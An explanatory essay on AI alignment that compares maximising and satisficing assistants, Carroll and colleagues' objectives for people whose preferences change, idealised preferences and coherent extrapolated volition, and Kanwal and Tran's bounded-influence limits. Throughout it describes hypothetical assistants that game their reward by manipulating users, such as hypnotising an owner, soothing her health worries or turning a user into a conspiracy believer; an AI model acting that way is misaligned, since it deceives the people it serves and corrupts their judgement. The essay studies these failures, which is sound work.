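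Pihlakas and Kuriakose say that these failures resemble those of a runaway maximiser, but they also suggest that a language model tends to repeat its own earlier actions, so a slight increase can turn into a steady one. The second explanation seems more likely, because a maximiser would have stopped when it started losing points. Both models were small and are now old, and the researchers found the patterns partly by reading the logs. Whether an assistant is maximising or repeating itself, its owner still ends up with too many cookies. Designers who write a limit into the goal also have to check that the system still keeps to it after running for a long time.

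### The demand for maximisers

Even if designers learn to build systems that stop when the result is good enough, people may not want them. Marklund and colleagues explain that rewarding outcomes is appealing because a designer could reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. A system that imitates human researchers, by contrast, is unlikely to go far beyond what they can do. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that limiting a system's abilities limits the value it can produce, and they call finding a safeguard without this drawback an important open problem.

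Competition would add to the pressure. Suppose two companies sell assistants that quantilise, and one switches from choosing among the top 10% of plans to choosing among the top 1%. Its average score rises from 9.5 to 9.95, which it can advertise. The expected harm rises from 1 to 10, but neither company can measure that, and customers who have come to want twenty cookies won't complain. Redwood Research expects a similar temptation with its own proposal. If satisfied systems are less useful, developers may hold back more of what the systems want or drop the deals.

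*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) disputes the assumption that maximisers achieve more. It argues that a language model forced to reject every consideration that doesn't raise one score would be less flexible and creative, and so worse even at raising that score. A good idea for the bakery, for example, might come from thinking about something else. On this view, a company that built an obsessive maximiser would have a product that was unpleasant and worked poorly.

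This is a reasonable prediction about clumsy attempts to force today's language models to care about one thing. It is less convincing about maximisers in general, because a capable maximiser with a single goal would still search widely whenever that helped. AlphaZero, the chess program, aimed only at winning, and grandmasters admired its play for its originality.

A better reply is that buyers often don't want a higher score. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a buyer who could have measured true quality would have stopped optimising at its peak. Many everyday tasks also have a natural stopping point. Once the owner has the two cookies she wants, a maximiser has nothing useful to add. Demand for maximisers will be stronger where people do want as much as they can get, as with profits, military strength or years of healthy life. A company that sells a cautious system for those purposes will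 have to persuade its customers to accept a visibly smaller gain to avoid harm they can't see.

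## What a person would want if far more capable

Even a cautious assistant has to serve somebody's wants, and its owner's wants may change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that request and order her some fast food. Obeying would break the assistant's word to her earlier self, but refusing would overrule the person she is now.

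Suppose that in the meantime the assistant had soothed Alice's worries about her health, because she is easier to satisfy when she is carefree than when she needs daily encouragement to eat vegetables. She is now content and approves of what it did, though she would have been horrified before it changed her.

Designers could have the assistant serve what a person wants now, what she will want later, or what she would want if she knew more and thought more clearly. The third option, her idealised preferences, is attractive because it seems to offer a standard that neither a passing craving nor hypnosis can change.

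### Eight ways to score a changing person

In the usual model of reinforcement learning, a single function *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) gives the reward when action *a* takes the world from state *s* to state *s*′. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of functions *R*θ, one for each of the person's possible states of mind θ. Her state of mind includes anything that affects how she judges events, such as her preferences, beliefs and mood. The system's actions can change it. Each function can score any action, so what the assistant does in June can be scored by the owner's state of mind in January.

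If one way of acting is best by every state of mind the person could reach, the designers have nothing to decide. Otherwise they have to choose whose judgement counts. In one example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer. If it leaves him alone for a day, he returns to his original state of mind. His scores for a day are:

| | System shows him conspiracy theories | System leaves him alone |
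|---|---|---|
| Judged by the original Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Judged by Bob the believer | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the system scores each day by what Bob thinks at the start of that day. Leaving him alone earns a total of 100 over ten days. Showing him conspiracy theories every day loses 100 on the first day and then earns 100 on each of the other nine, which totals 800.

Carroll and colleagues compare this objective with seven others:

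| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | Changing her early can pay off later |
| Final | The person's at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial | The person's at the start | It can lock her in or make her miserable |
| Natural shifts | The one she would have had without the system | She can't improve on that course with its help |
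| Constrained real-time | Hers at each moment, but the system may not alter how her preferences develop | Often the system can do little or nothing |
| Myopic | Hers at this moment, looking one step ahead | It misses delayed harm and is less capable |
| Privileged | One state of mind the designers choose | The designers have to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every state of mind she could reach | Often the system can do nothing |

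The fault in real-time scoring is quite general. Carroll and colleagues considered people who can change in one way and never change back. They proved that a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change if it can earn a higher average reward afterward than it ever could without the change.

Final scoring has some appeal because people often judge better in hindsight. It is worse for Bob, because under this scoring converting him earns 100 instead of 10 on the first day. Carroll and colleagues liken it to training chatbots on people's comparisons of finished answers, which can reward flattery.

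Initial scoring can still lead a system to change someone, as with the owner who gave up cookies. Scoring by natural shifts can too. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. Left alone, he never acts on the ambition but keeps it. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him to become a poet and keep him at it after he finds that he hates it.

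A system that optimizes only for immediate reward can't plan to change people, but it may change them by accident. For example, clickbait earns a click now but makes users distrust the recommendations later. A system that optimizes over a longer period can take this distrust into account, which is one reason YouTube explored such systems.

ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. It allows a way of acting only if the person would judge it at least as good as doing nothing in every state of mind she could reach. Among the permitted ways, the system picks one where any change that would be better as judged from one state of mind would be worse as judged from another. Under this rule, a household assistant could repair a gas leak, because the owner wants that whatever she thinks of cookies, but it couldn't give her a leaflet about sugar if she would rather not read it in some state of mind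 she could reach.

The objectives thus tend to permit too much or forbid too much, and adjusting the numbers won't help. Carroll and colleagues show this with a second example, in which Diana is lying on the sofa looking at her phone and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. When she is tired, she hates being nudged. Once she gets going, she is glad of it and thinks the trainer should nudge her on tired days too. Her scores are the same as Bob's, so any rule based only on scores must treat them alike. If it leads the trainer to get Diana exercising, it also leads to Bob being turned into a conspiracy theorist.

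The model leaves out whatever makes Bob's case different. To include it, the designers would need to know what it is. Idealised preferences become relevant under the privileged objective, in which the designers choose one state of mind as the right one.

### The improved self as adviser

If someone reaches for a glass of bleach because she thinks it is water, a helpful assistant gives her water. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, by the LessWrong forum contributor crazy88 and a co-author, uses this example to introduce the idea that what is good for a person is what she would want if she were fully informed. The idea goes back at least to the philosopher Henry Sidgwick in 1874.

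The simple version misses useful wants that full information would remove. Someone who wants to see a film would benefit from looking up when it starts, but a fully informed version of her would already know and have no wish to look. In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton avoided this problem by asking what the improved self would want the actual self to want. This improved self is "fully and vividly informed" about herself and her circumstances, and makes no mistakes in reasoning.

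Suppose the cookie assistant's owner has high blood sugar, doesn't know it, and wants two cookies a day. The improved owner knows her exact blood sugar and doesn't need a blood test, but she wants the actual owner to have one. She also knows that the actual owner, whenever she gives up cookies entirely, lasts nine days and then eats a whole tin. The improved owner could happily give up cookies, but she might want the actual owner to want one a day. An assistant following Railton would suggest a blood test and bring one cookie a day.

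This standard is better than always serving two cookies, or serving however many the owner could be hypnotized into wanting. But the assistant has to predict the advice of a more capable owner who doesn't exist, and an owner who doesn't know she has high blood sugar will notice only that a cookie is missing.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Railton was explaining what it means for something to be good for a person. Yudkowsky (2004) wanted a goal for a superintelligent AI. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* proposes that this goal start from what humankind as a whole would want under improved conditions. He thought programmers should not write their own moral principles into such a machine, since they might be wrong and everyone else would have to live with the result. His definition has several clauses, and each changes what the cookie eater would count as wanting.

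The first condition is that we "knew more". Yudkowsky imagines a man called Fred who asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B. In the same sense, an owner who would eat fewer cookies if she knew about her blood sugar already wants fewer than two.

If we also "thought faster", which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better, we would see easier ways of getting what we want. The owner might realise that she eats the second cookie because she is bored at four o'clock, and that a walk would do just as well.

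Yudkowsky then supposes that we "were more the people we wished we were". Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred. Yudkowsky would exclude the killing from Fred's volition. The owner who wants five cookies at midnight but wishes she didn't is in a similar but milder position, and her wish to change counts against the five cookies.

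The improved people must also have "grown up farther together". The owner's view of cookies would develop through conversations with her doctor and her sister, and their views would develop too. Yudkowsky did not want a system to predict what someone would become if she made all her decisions alone in a padded cell.

The remaining clauses cover what the system should do with the results. It should act where the predictions converge. If the owner is equally likely to give up sugar or open a bakery, it should leave both options open until she decides. It should also act where different people's wishes fit together. A strong, settled preference of 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one of 60%, so Yudkowsky did not mean a majority vote.

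The last two clauses apply the method to itself. The system extrapolates people as they wish to be extrapolated, so the owner could ask it to ignore a craving she got from an advertisement. It also interprets the results as they wish, which Yudkowsky took to mean that the process could rewrite or replace itself if people turned out to want that. He meant the definition only as a starting point, from which humanity could choose something better.

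Yudkowsky knew that such predictions could be badly wrong. He used "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. She would readily agree with a short-distance result once she heard the explanation, but would find a long-distance one incomprehensible. He suggested that distant selves should have more power to prevent things than to demand them. For example, if our very distant selves would probably place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't grasp, that is a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason not to destroy the cheesecakes we have.

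He also considered having someone look at the predicted outcome before the system acted on it. This person, the Last Judge, could answer only yes or no. But an honest judge might reject a good future. Many people in 1800 would have been appalled by the year 2000, partly because of changes we now think were among the best.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, recommends the idea only to designers who already trust their ability to align a system with a complicated goal. It adds that nearly everyone might agree that they don't want to be turned into paperclips and still disagree about pizza toppings. How many cookies the owner should have is more like the question of toppings. Humankind's extrapolated volition would probably not settle it, so the assistant would need a version for one person. That version is very close to Railton's adviser and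 is open to the same objections.

### Whether one person can compare every life

To advise the owner, her improved self has to compare a life with cookies to a life without them. According to crazy88 and the co-author, the philosopher David Sobel argued in 1994 that we can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one may spoil our judgement of another. A cookie tastes sickly after ten years without sugar, and an apple tastes of very little after ten years of cookies, so nobody can try both lives without the first affecting their judgement of the second.

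The adviser could perhaps live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all her memories at the end. Sobel objected that suddenly remembering a life is very different from living it, so the adviser still might not judge it fairly. The experience might also drive her mad. Even if it didn't, her views could change from one year to the next, and it isn't clear which year's advice to follow. Having known perfection, she might also see the owner's ordinary life as we would see life after a severe brain injury, and conclude that the owner would be better off dead.

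crazy88 and the co-author reply with a parliament, an idea they take from Bostrom. The system would simulate several versions of the owner, extrapolated from different starting points along different paths, and let them vote and make deals. A version who had lived without sugar could bargain with one who had eaten it daily. Nobody would need to forget anything, and the disagreement between versions would become something to negotiate. Sobel's worry about a perfected adviser who finds ordinary life worthless would remain.

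Having a parliament of simulated versions of a person vote on what that person would want raises new difficulties. No member has lived every life, and somebody has to choose the members. If most of the possible paths end in madness, members chosen at random would mostly be mad. The simulated versions might also be detailed enough to matter morally, in which case the system couldn't simply delete them after the vote. One commenter asked why a vote should settle how to weigh one person's different selves when few people think it settles how to weigh the interests of different people. This objection is serious if the vote is meant to define what is good, but it matters less if an assistant just needs a reasonable answer to an everyday question quickly.

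A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, evidently Yudkowsky, questions whether the adviser needs to live the lives. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin a splendid idea, but he doesn't want that to count as a reason to give him heroin. He would rather use his present values to judge an accurate prediction of the addict's life. He also explains the advice to die as a quirk of human judgement. People feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain, so a perfected self sees the ordinary life as a terrible loss. An adviser that assessed the ordinary life without comparing it to its own would not see it that way.

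Judging by a person's present values handles the hypnosis case, because the owner's later delight in twenty cookies would not count. But it also discounts every other acquired taste. Someone who has come to love opera judges it by values she didn't have before, and we would usually think she had learned something. This approach therefore has much of the same trouble as initial scoring.

### Whether the improved self has any authority

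Even if the comparison could be made perfectly, the actual owner might ask why she should listen to a version of herself who has vividly imagined ten thousand lives and now has little in common with her. The philosopher Connie Rosati argued that the judgements of our fully informed selves lack authority over us.

Beaulieu's (1997) thesis, *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, examines Rosati's objection that the theory identifies a person with her present motives and then adds information. People also have ideals about what kind of person to be, and these may conflict with their present motives. More information about cookies, however vivid, isn't enough for the owner to decide whether to become someone who cares less about them.

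Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are among her motives, so a fully informed self would have them too. This works well for the owner who already wishes she cared less about cookies, but less well if the information changes the person's ideals. After imagining enough lives, a woman who admires self-denial might come to admire people who enjoy themselves. Her fully informed self would then recommend the second cookie for reasons the actual woman despises.

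Rosati also proposed a more modest standard, under which something can be good for a person only if she could care about it under ordinary good conditions, such as being calm and knowing the available facts. An owner who has talked to her doctor and slept on the decision meets these conditions, and she is easy to consult because she is a real person. But she may share the blind spots of everyone around her, and idealising was largely meant to escape those.

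*On the limits of idealized values* similarly considers different ways of idealising a person, such as giving her all the relevant information or having her imagine the facts vividly. It argues that the resulting hypothetical selves have no authority over what she should value unless she chooses to give it to them. If that is right, the improved owner is an adviser whose advice the actual owner may decline.

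### The order of learning

Different routes to the same knowledge can also produce different advisers. Suppose the owner's doctor truthfully explains the risks of sugar and recommends no cookies, while her grandmother truthfully explains what baking has meant to the family and recommends four a day. Each conversation moves the owner halfway from what she wanted before it to what the speaker recommends.

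She starts out wanting two cookies. If the doctor speaks first, she goes down to one and then up to 2.5 after her grandmother speaks. If her grandmother speaks first, she goes up to three and then down to 1.5 after the doctor speaks. She hears the same things from the same two people in both cases, but the order changes the result by one cookie.

More conversation doesn't settle how many cookies she wants. If her grandmother and her doctor keep taking turns, she ends up wanting about 2.7 after every talk with her grandmother and 1.3 after every talk with her doctor. The invented rule exaggerates a familiar tendency to agree with whoever spoke last.

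Designers could define the improved owner as someone who weighs everything at once. This works for questions of fact, because a perfect reasoner reaches the same conclusion whatever order the evidence comes in. But the doctor and the grandmother agree on the facts and disagree about how much a family tradition matters compared with a lower risk of illness, and perfect reasoning about evidence doesn't settle that.

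Yudkowsky accepted that different reasonable definitions of volition might lead his proposal to the same endpoint, or to different ones that each looked best by their own standard. He was prepared to accept any of them as long as it was a nice place to live. That is sensible if all the endpoints are good, but someone has to recognise a good one without relying on the definition that produced it.

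### Teaching and hypnosis

Choosing the order of a person's conversations gives an assistant considerable influence over what she ends up wanting. Suppose its designers score it on wants satisfied, forbid it to lie, and tell it to serve whatever its owner wants after a series of honest conversations. It will arrange for her grandmother to speak last so that she ends up wanting cookies, which are easy to provide, even though everything she hears is true and comes from people who love her.

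A person's idealised preferences are what she would want after a process of improvement, rather than what she happens to want. Using them was supposed to rule out hypnosis, but hypnosis is also a process that changes what a person wants. The designers can't say that talking to a doctor improves her and a trance doesn't unless they already know what separates teaching from hypnosis.

A person's approval afterwards can't separate acceptable influence from unacceptable influence, because the hypnotised owner approves wholeheartedly. Approval beforehand can't either, because Diana says no to her trainer when she is tired, and a child can't approve in advance of tastes that she can't yet imagine. Forbidding all deliberate influence would be too strict, since schools and public health campaigns set out to change what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) gives the example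 of smoking, which many people regard as a proper target for persuasion or treatment because addiction and misinformation have shaped the wish to smoke.

A more promising test is whether the influence would have worked just as well if its message had been false. If the blood test had been normal, the doctor would have had nothing to warn about, or the owner could have looked at the result and ignored her, but a trance would work whatever the owner's blood sugar was. By this test, the conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments are partly suspect, because the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

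The test can't detect an assistant that chooses which truths to tell and when. It is also of little use for tastes, since learning to like ginger doesn't involve believing anything about ginger. Yudkowsky's notion of distance may help there. If the owner would readily agree to acquire the taste once someone explained how it would happen, the change seems fairly harmless. However, an extremely persuasive system could get her to agree readily to almost anything, so it matters who explains it.

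### Why behaviour doesn't settle the matter

To work out what the owner really wants by observing her, the assistant would have to identify her mistakes and subtract them, and identifying a mistake requires knowing what she was trying to do. Recording every cookie she takes and noticing which ones she regrets would therefore not be enough to avoid these arguments.

Suppose the owner eats five cookies every night. She may want five and act on that. She may want two but eat three more because she has weak self-control. Or she may want as few as possible but have a mind that always makes her do the opposite of what she wants. All three explanations predict five cookies every night, so watching her for more nights can't show which is right.

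If she says she regrets the last three, the explanations can fit that too. She may sincerely regret them, or she may have wanted five and say otherwise because people disapprove of greed. Her words are also behaviour, so the assistant needs a theory of how they relate to what she wants.

Carroll and colleagues cite two sources for the claim that people's biases cannot, in general, be learned from their behaviour. In one of them, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), Paul Christiano argued that the difficulty remains even with unlimited data about what a person would do in every situation. A system with that data could predict her behaviour perfectly, but its predictions would include her mistakes. To do better than she does, the system needs a model of which parts of her behaviour are mistakes.

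Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2019) shows that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour, as scientists would, does not in general reveal what she wants. "She always picks what she likes best" and "she always picks what she likes least" predict the same behaviour if the second explanation reverses the order of her likes, and the two are about equally simple. The true explanation, with its particular mix of appetite, habit and boredom, is probably longer than either.

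The usual methods of learning preferences assume that people are roughly rational. According to Carroll and colleagues, this assumption can lead a system to conclude that a weak chess player is trying to lose. Similarly, the cookie assistant would conclude that its owner wants five cookies at midnight.

Despite these results, people work out what their friends want all the time, and nobody seriously believes that the owner does the opposite of everything she wants. We can do this because we interpret what we see using assumptions about human beings, such as that late-night snacking is often a lapse. A language model can learn many of the same assumptions from text, but the results show that it cannot learn them from behaviour alone. A system that learned them from people would also learn our disagreements, including about whether eating five cookies at midnight is a lapse or a pleasure.

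Carroll and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about trying to learn a person's true preferences. Anyone who tries must either correct the biased answers she gives or put her in a position to give unbiased ones. Correcting her answers requires a theory of her mistakes, which is missing, and getting unbiased ones requires a state of mind that nobody can reach. One philosopher's version of the ideal observer, for example, had to be omniscient.

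### Following instructions and checking back

An assistant does not need a theory of its owner's true preferences if it follows her present instructions and asks when it is unsure. Most good employees behave this way. A robot in an assistance game also has a reason to ask its owner when it is unsure what she wants.

Yudkowsky recommended much the same for people, though he had invented a far more ambitious scheme for machines. He wrote that a friend helping Fred should act on a guess about what Fred would want only if Fred would readily agree with it. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should defer to him. Friends are too bad at predicting what an improved version of each other would want, and too fond of interfering for someone's own good, to be trusted to go further.

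Yudkowsky made an exception for very powerful helpers. He saw little moral difference between murdering Fred and warning him that his wish is dangerous, then granting it anyway, as a genie might. The exception makes sense when the harm is great and irreversible, but it doesn't apply to cookies, because the owner can change her mind tomorrow. Current AI systems are also closer to the friend than to the genie in their ability to predict what an improved person would want, so the friend's rule seems the better guide for now.

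It still doesn't settle Alice's case, because she gave two instructions. The assistant could remind her of the first, ask whether she has changed her mind, and order the food if she says yes. But an assistant that had spent months soothing her health worries would easily get a yes. Checking with her is a safeguard only if the assistant asks before influencing her and its score doesn't depend on her answer.

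Even an innocent question can influence her. Kanwal and Tran review research in which people's stated preferences varied with the wording of the question. For instance, people favoured a treatment more when they heard how many patients survived than when they heard how many died. "Would you like your usual two?" and "How many cookies would you like, given your blood sugar?" may well get different answers, and neither wording is neutral.

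An assistant that always follows instructions also can't help much with things its owner hasn't thought of. It could ask, but asking about everything would make it tiring to live with. Similarly, if people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, Yudkowsky wanted an immature AI to leave the matter pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down safely, rather than guess.

### Limits on how far a system may change someone

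A different approach is to accept that any system people use for long will change what they want, and to limit the size of the change. Kanwal and Tran treat this as a control problem, like keeping a boiler within its safe range. They call one of their proposed constraints bounded influence.

Designers first choose a baseline, π₀, which is a way of acting to compare the system with. It might be doing nothing or, for an educational system, teaching as a human tutor would. Let Δ(*t*) be the distance at time *t* between the preferences the person can be expected to have with the system and those she would have under the baseline. Kanwal and Tran require that

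- the sum of Δ(*t*) over the whole period is at most *B*
- Δ(*t*) is at most δ at every moment

Without the assistant, the owner in the kitchen example would keep wanting two cookies. If the designers measure distance in cookies and set δ to 1 and *B* to 30 for the year, the assistant is allowed to make her want three cookies for 30 days, or two and a half for 60, but never twenty.

An assistant scored on wants satisfied would still change her wants as much as the limits allow. Each extra want adds a net 0.9 a day to its score, so hypnotising her into wanting three cookies for the last 30 days of the year would gain it 27, minus 3 for the hypnosis. The total is 24, compared with about 5,900 without the limits. A penalty of 100 for hypnosis, far too small without the limits, would now more than outweigh the gain. Limiting the change therefore works well alongside other safeguards, though it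 doesn't remove the incentive.

The formulas need some repair. Kanwal and Tran intend the second limit to control how quickly preferences shift, but as written it caps how far they may be from the baseline at any moment. It would let the assistant raise the owner's appetite from two cookies to three overnight, but forbid a gradual rise to four over five years. To limit speed, the designers would have to cap how much the gap grows from one day to the next. The distance also compares averages, so an assistant that was equally likely to raise her appetite to four or reduce it to zero would appear to have no influence, because the average would stay at two.

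The proposal's main attraction is that nobody has to define manipulation, because the limits apply to every change, whatever its cause. For the same reason, they restrict good influence as much as bad. If the assistant persuades the owner to have a blood test and she then gives up cookies, her wants have moved by two, which breaks the limit. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of doing nothing is unsuitable for problems such as addiction, where leaving someone alone may be the worst thing to do. They leave others to choose the baseline, the measure of distance and the size of the limits, and each choice involves a judgement about which changes are acceptable.

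They propose further constraints to separate good changes from bad ones. The system must not increase a person's factual errors about matters that shape her preferences, which would forbid telling the owner that the cookies contain no sugar. She should also endorse what happened when she looks back at the end of the period. A hypnotised owner would easily meet that requirement, as she would under final scoring, so it has to be combined with the limit on influence.

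Kanwal and Tran suggest that the requirements should grow with a system's influence. A recipe website that someone visits twice a year hardly needs a limit, but an assistant that talks to its owner every afternoon for years does. Its designers would have to estimate what she would have wanted without it, and this becomes harder the longer she uses it.
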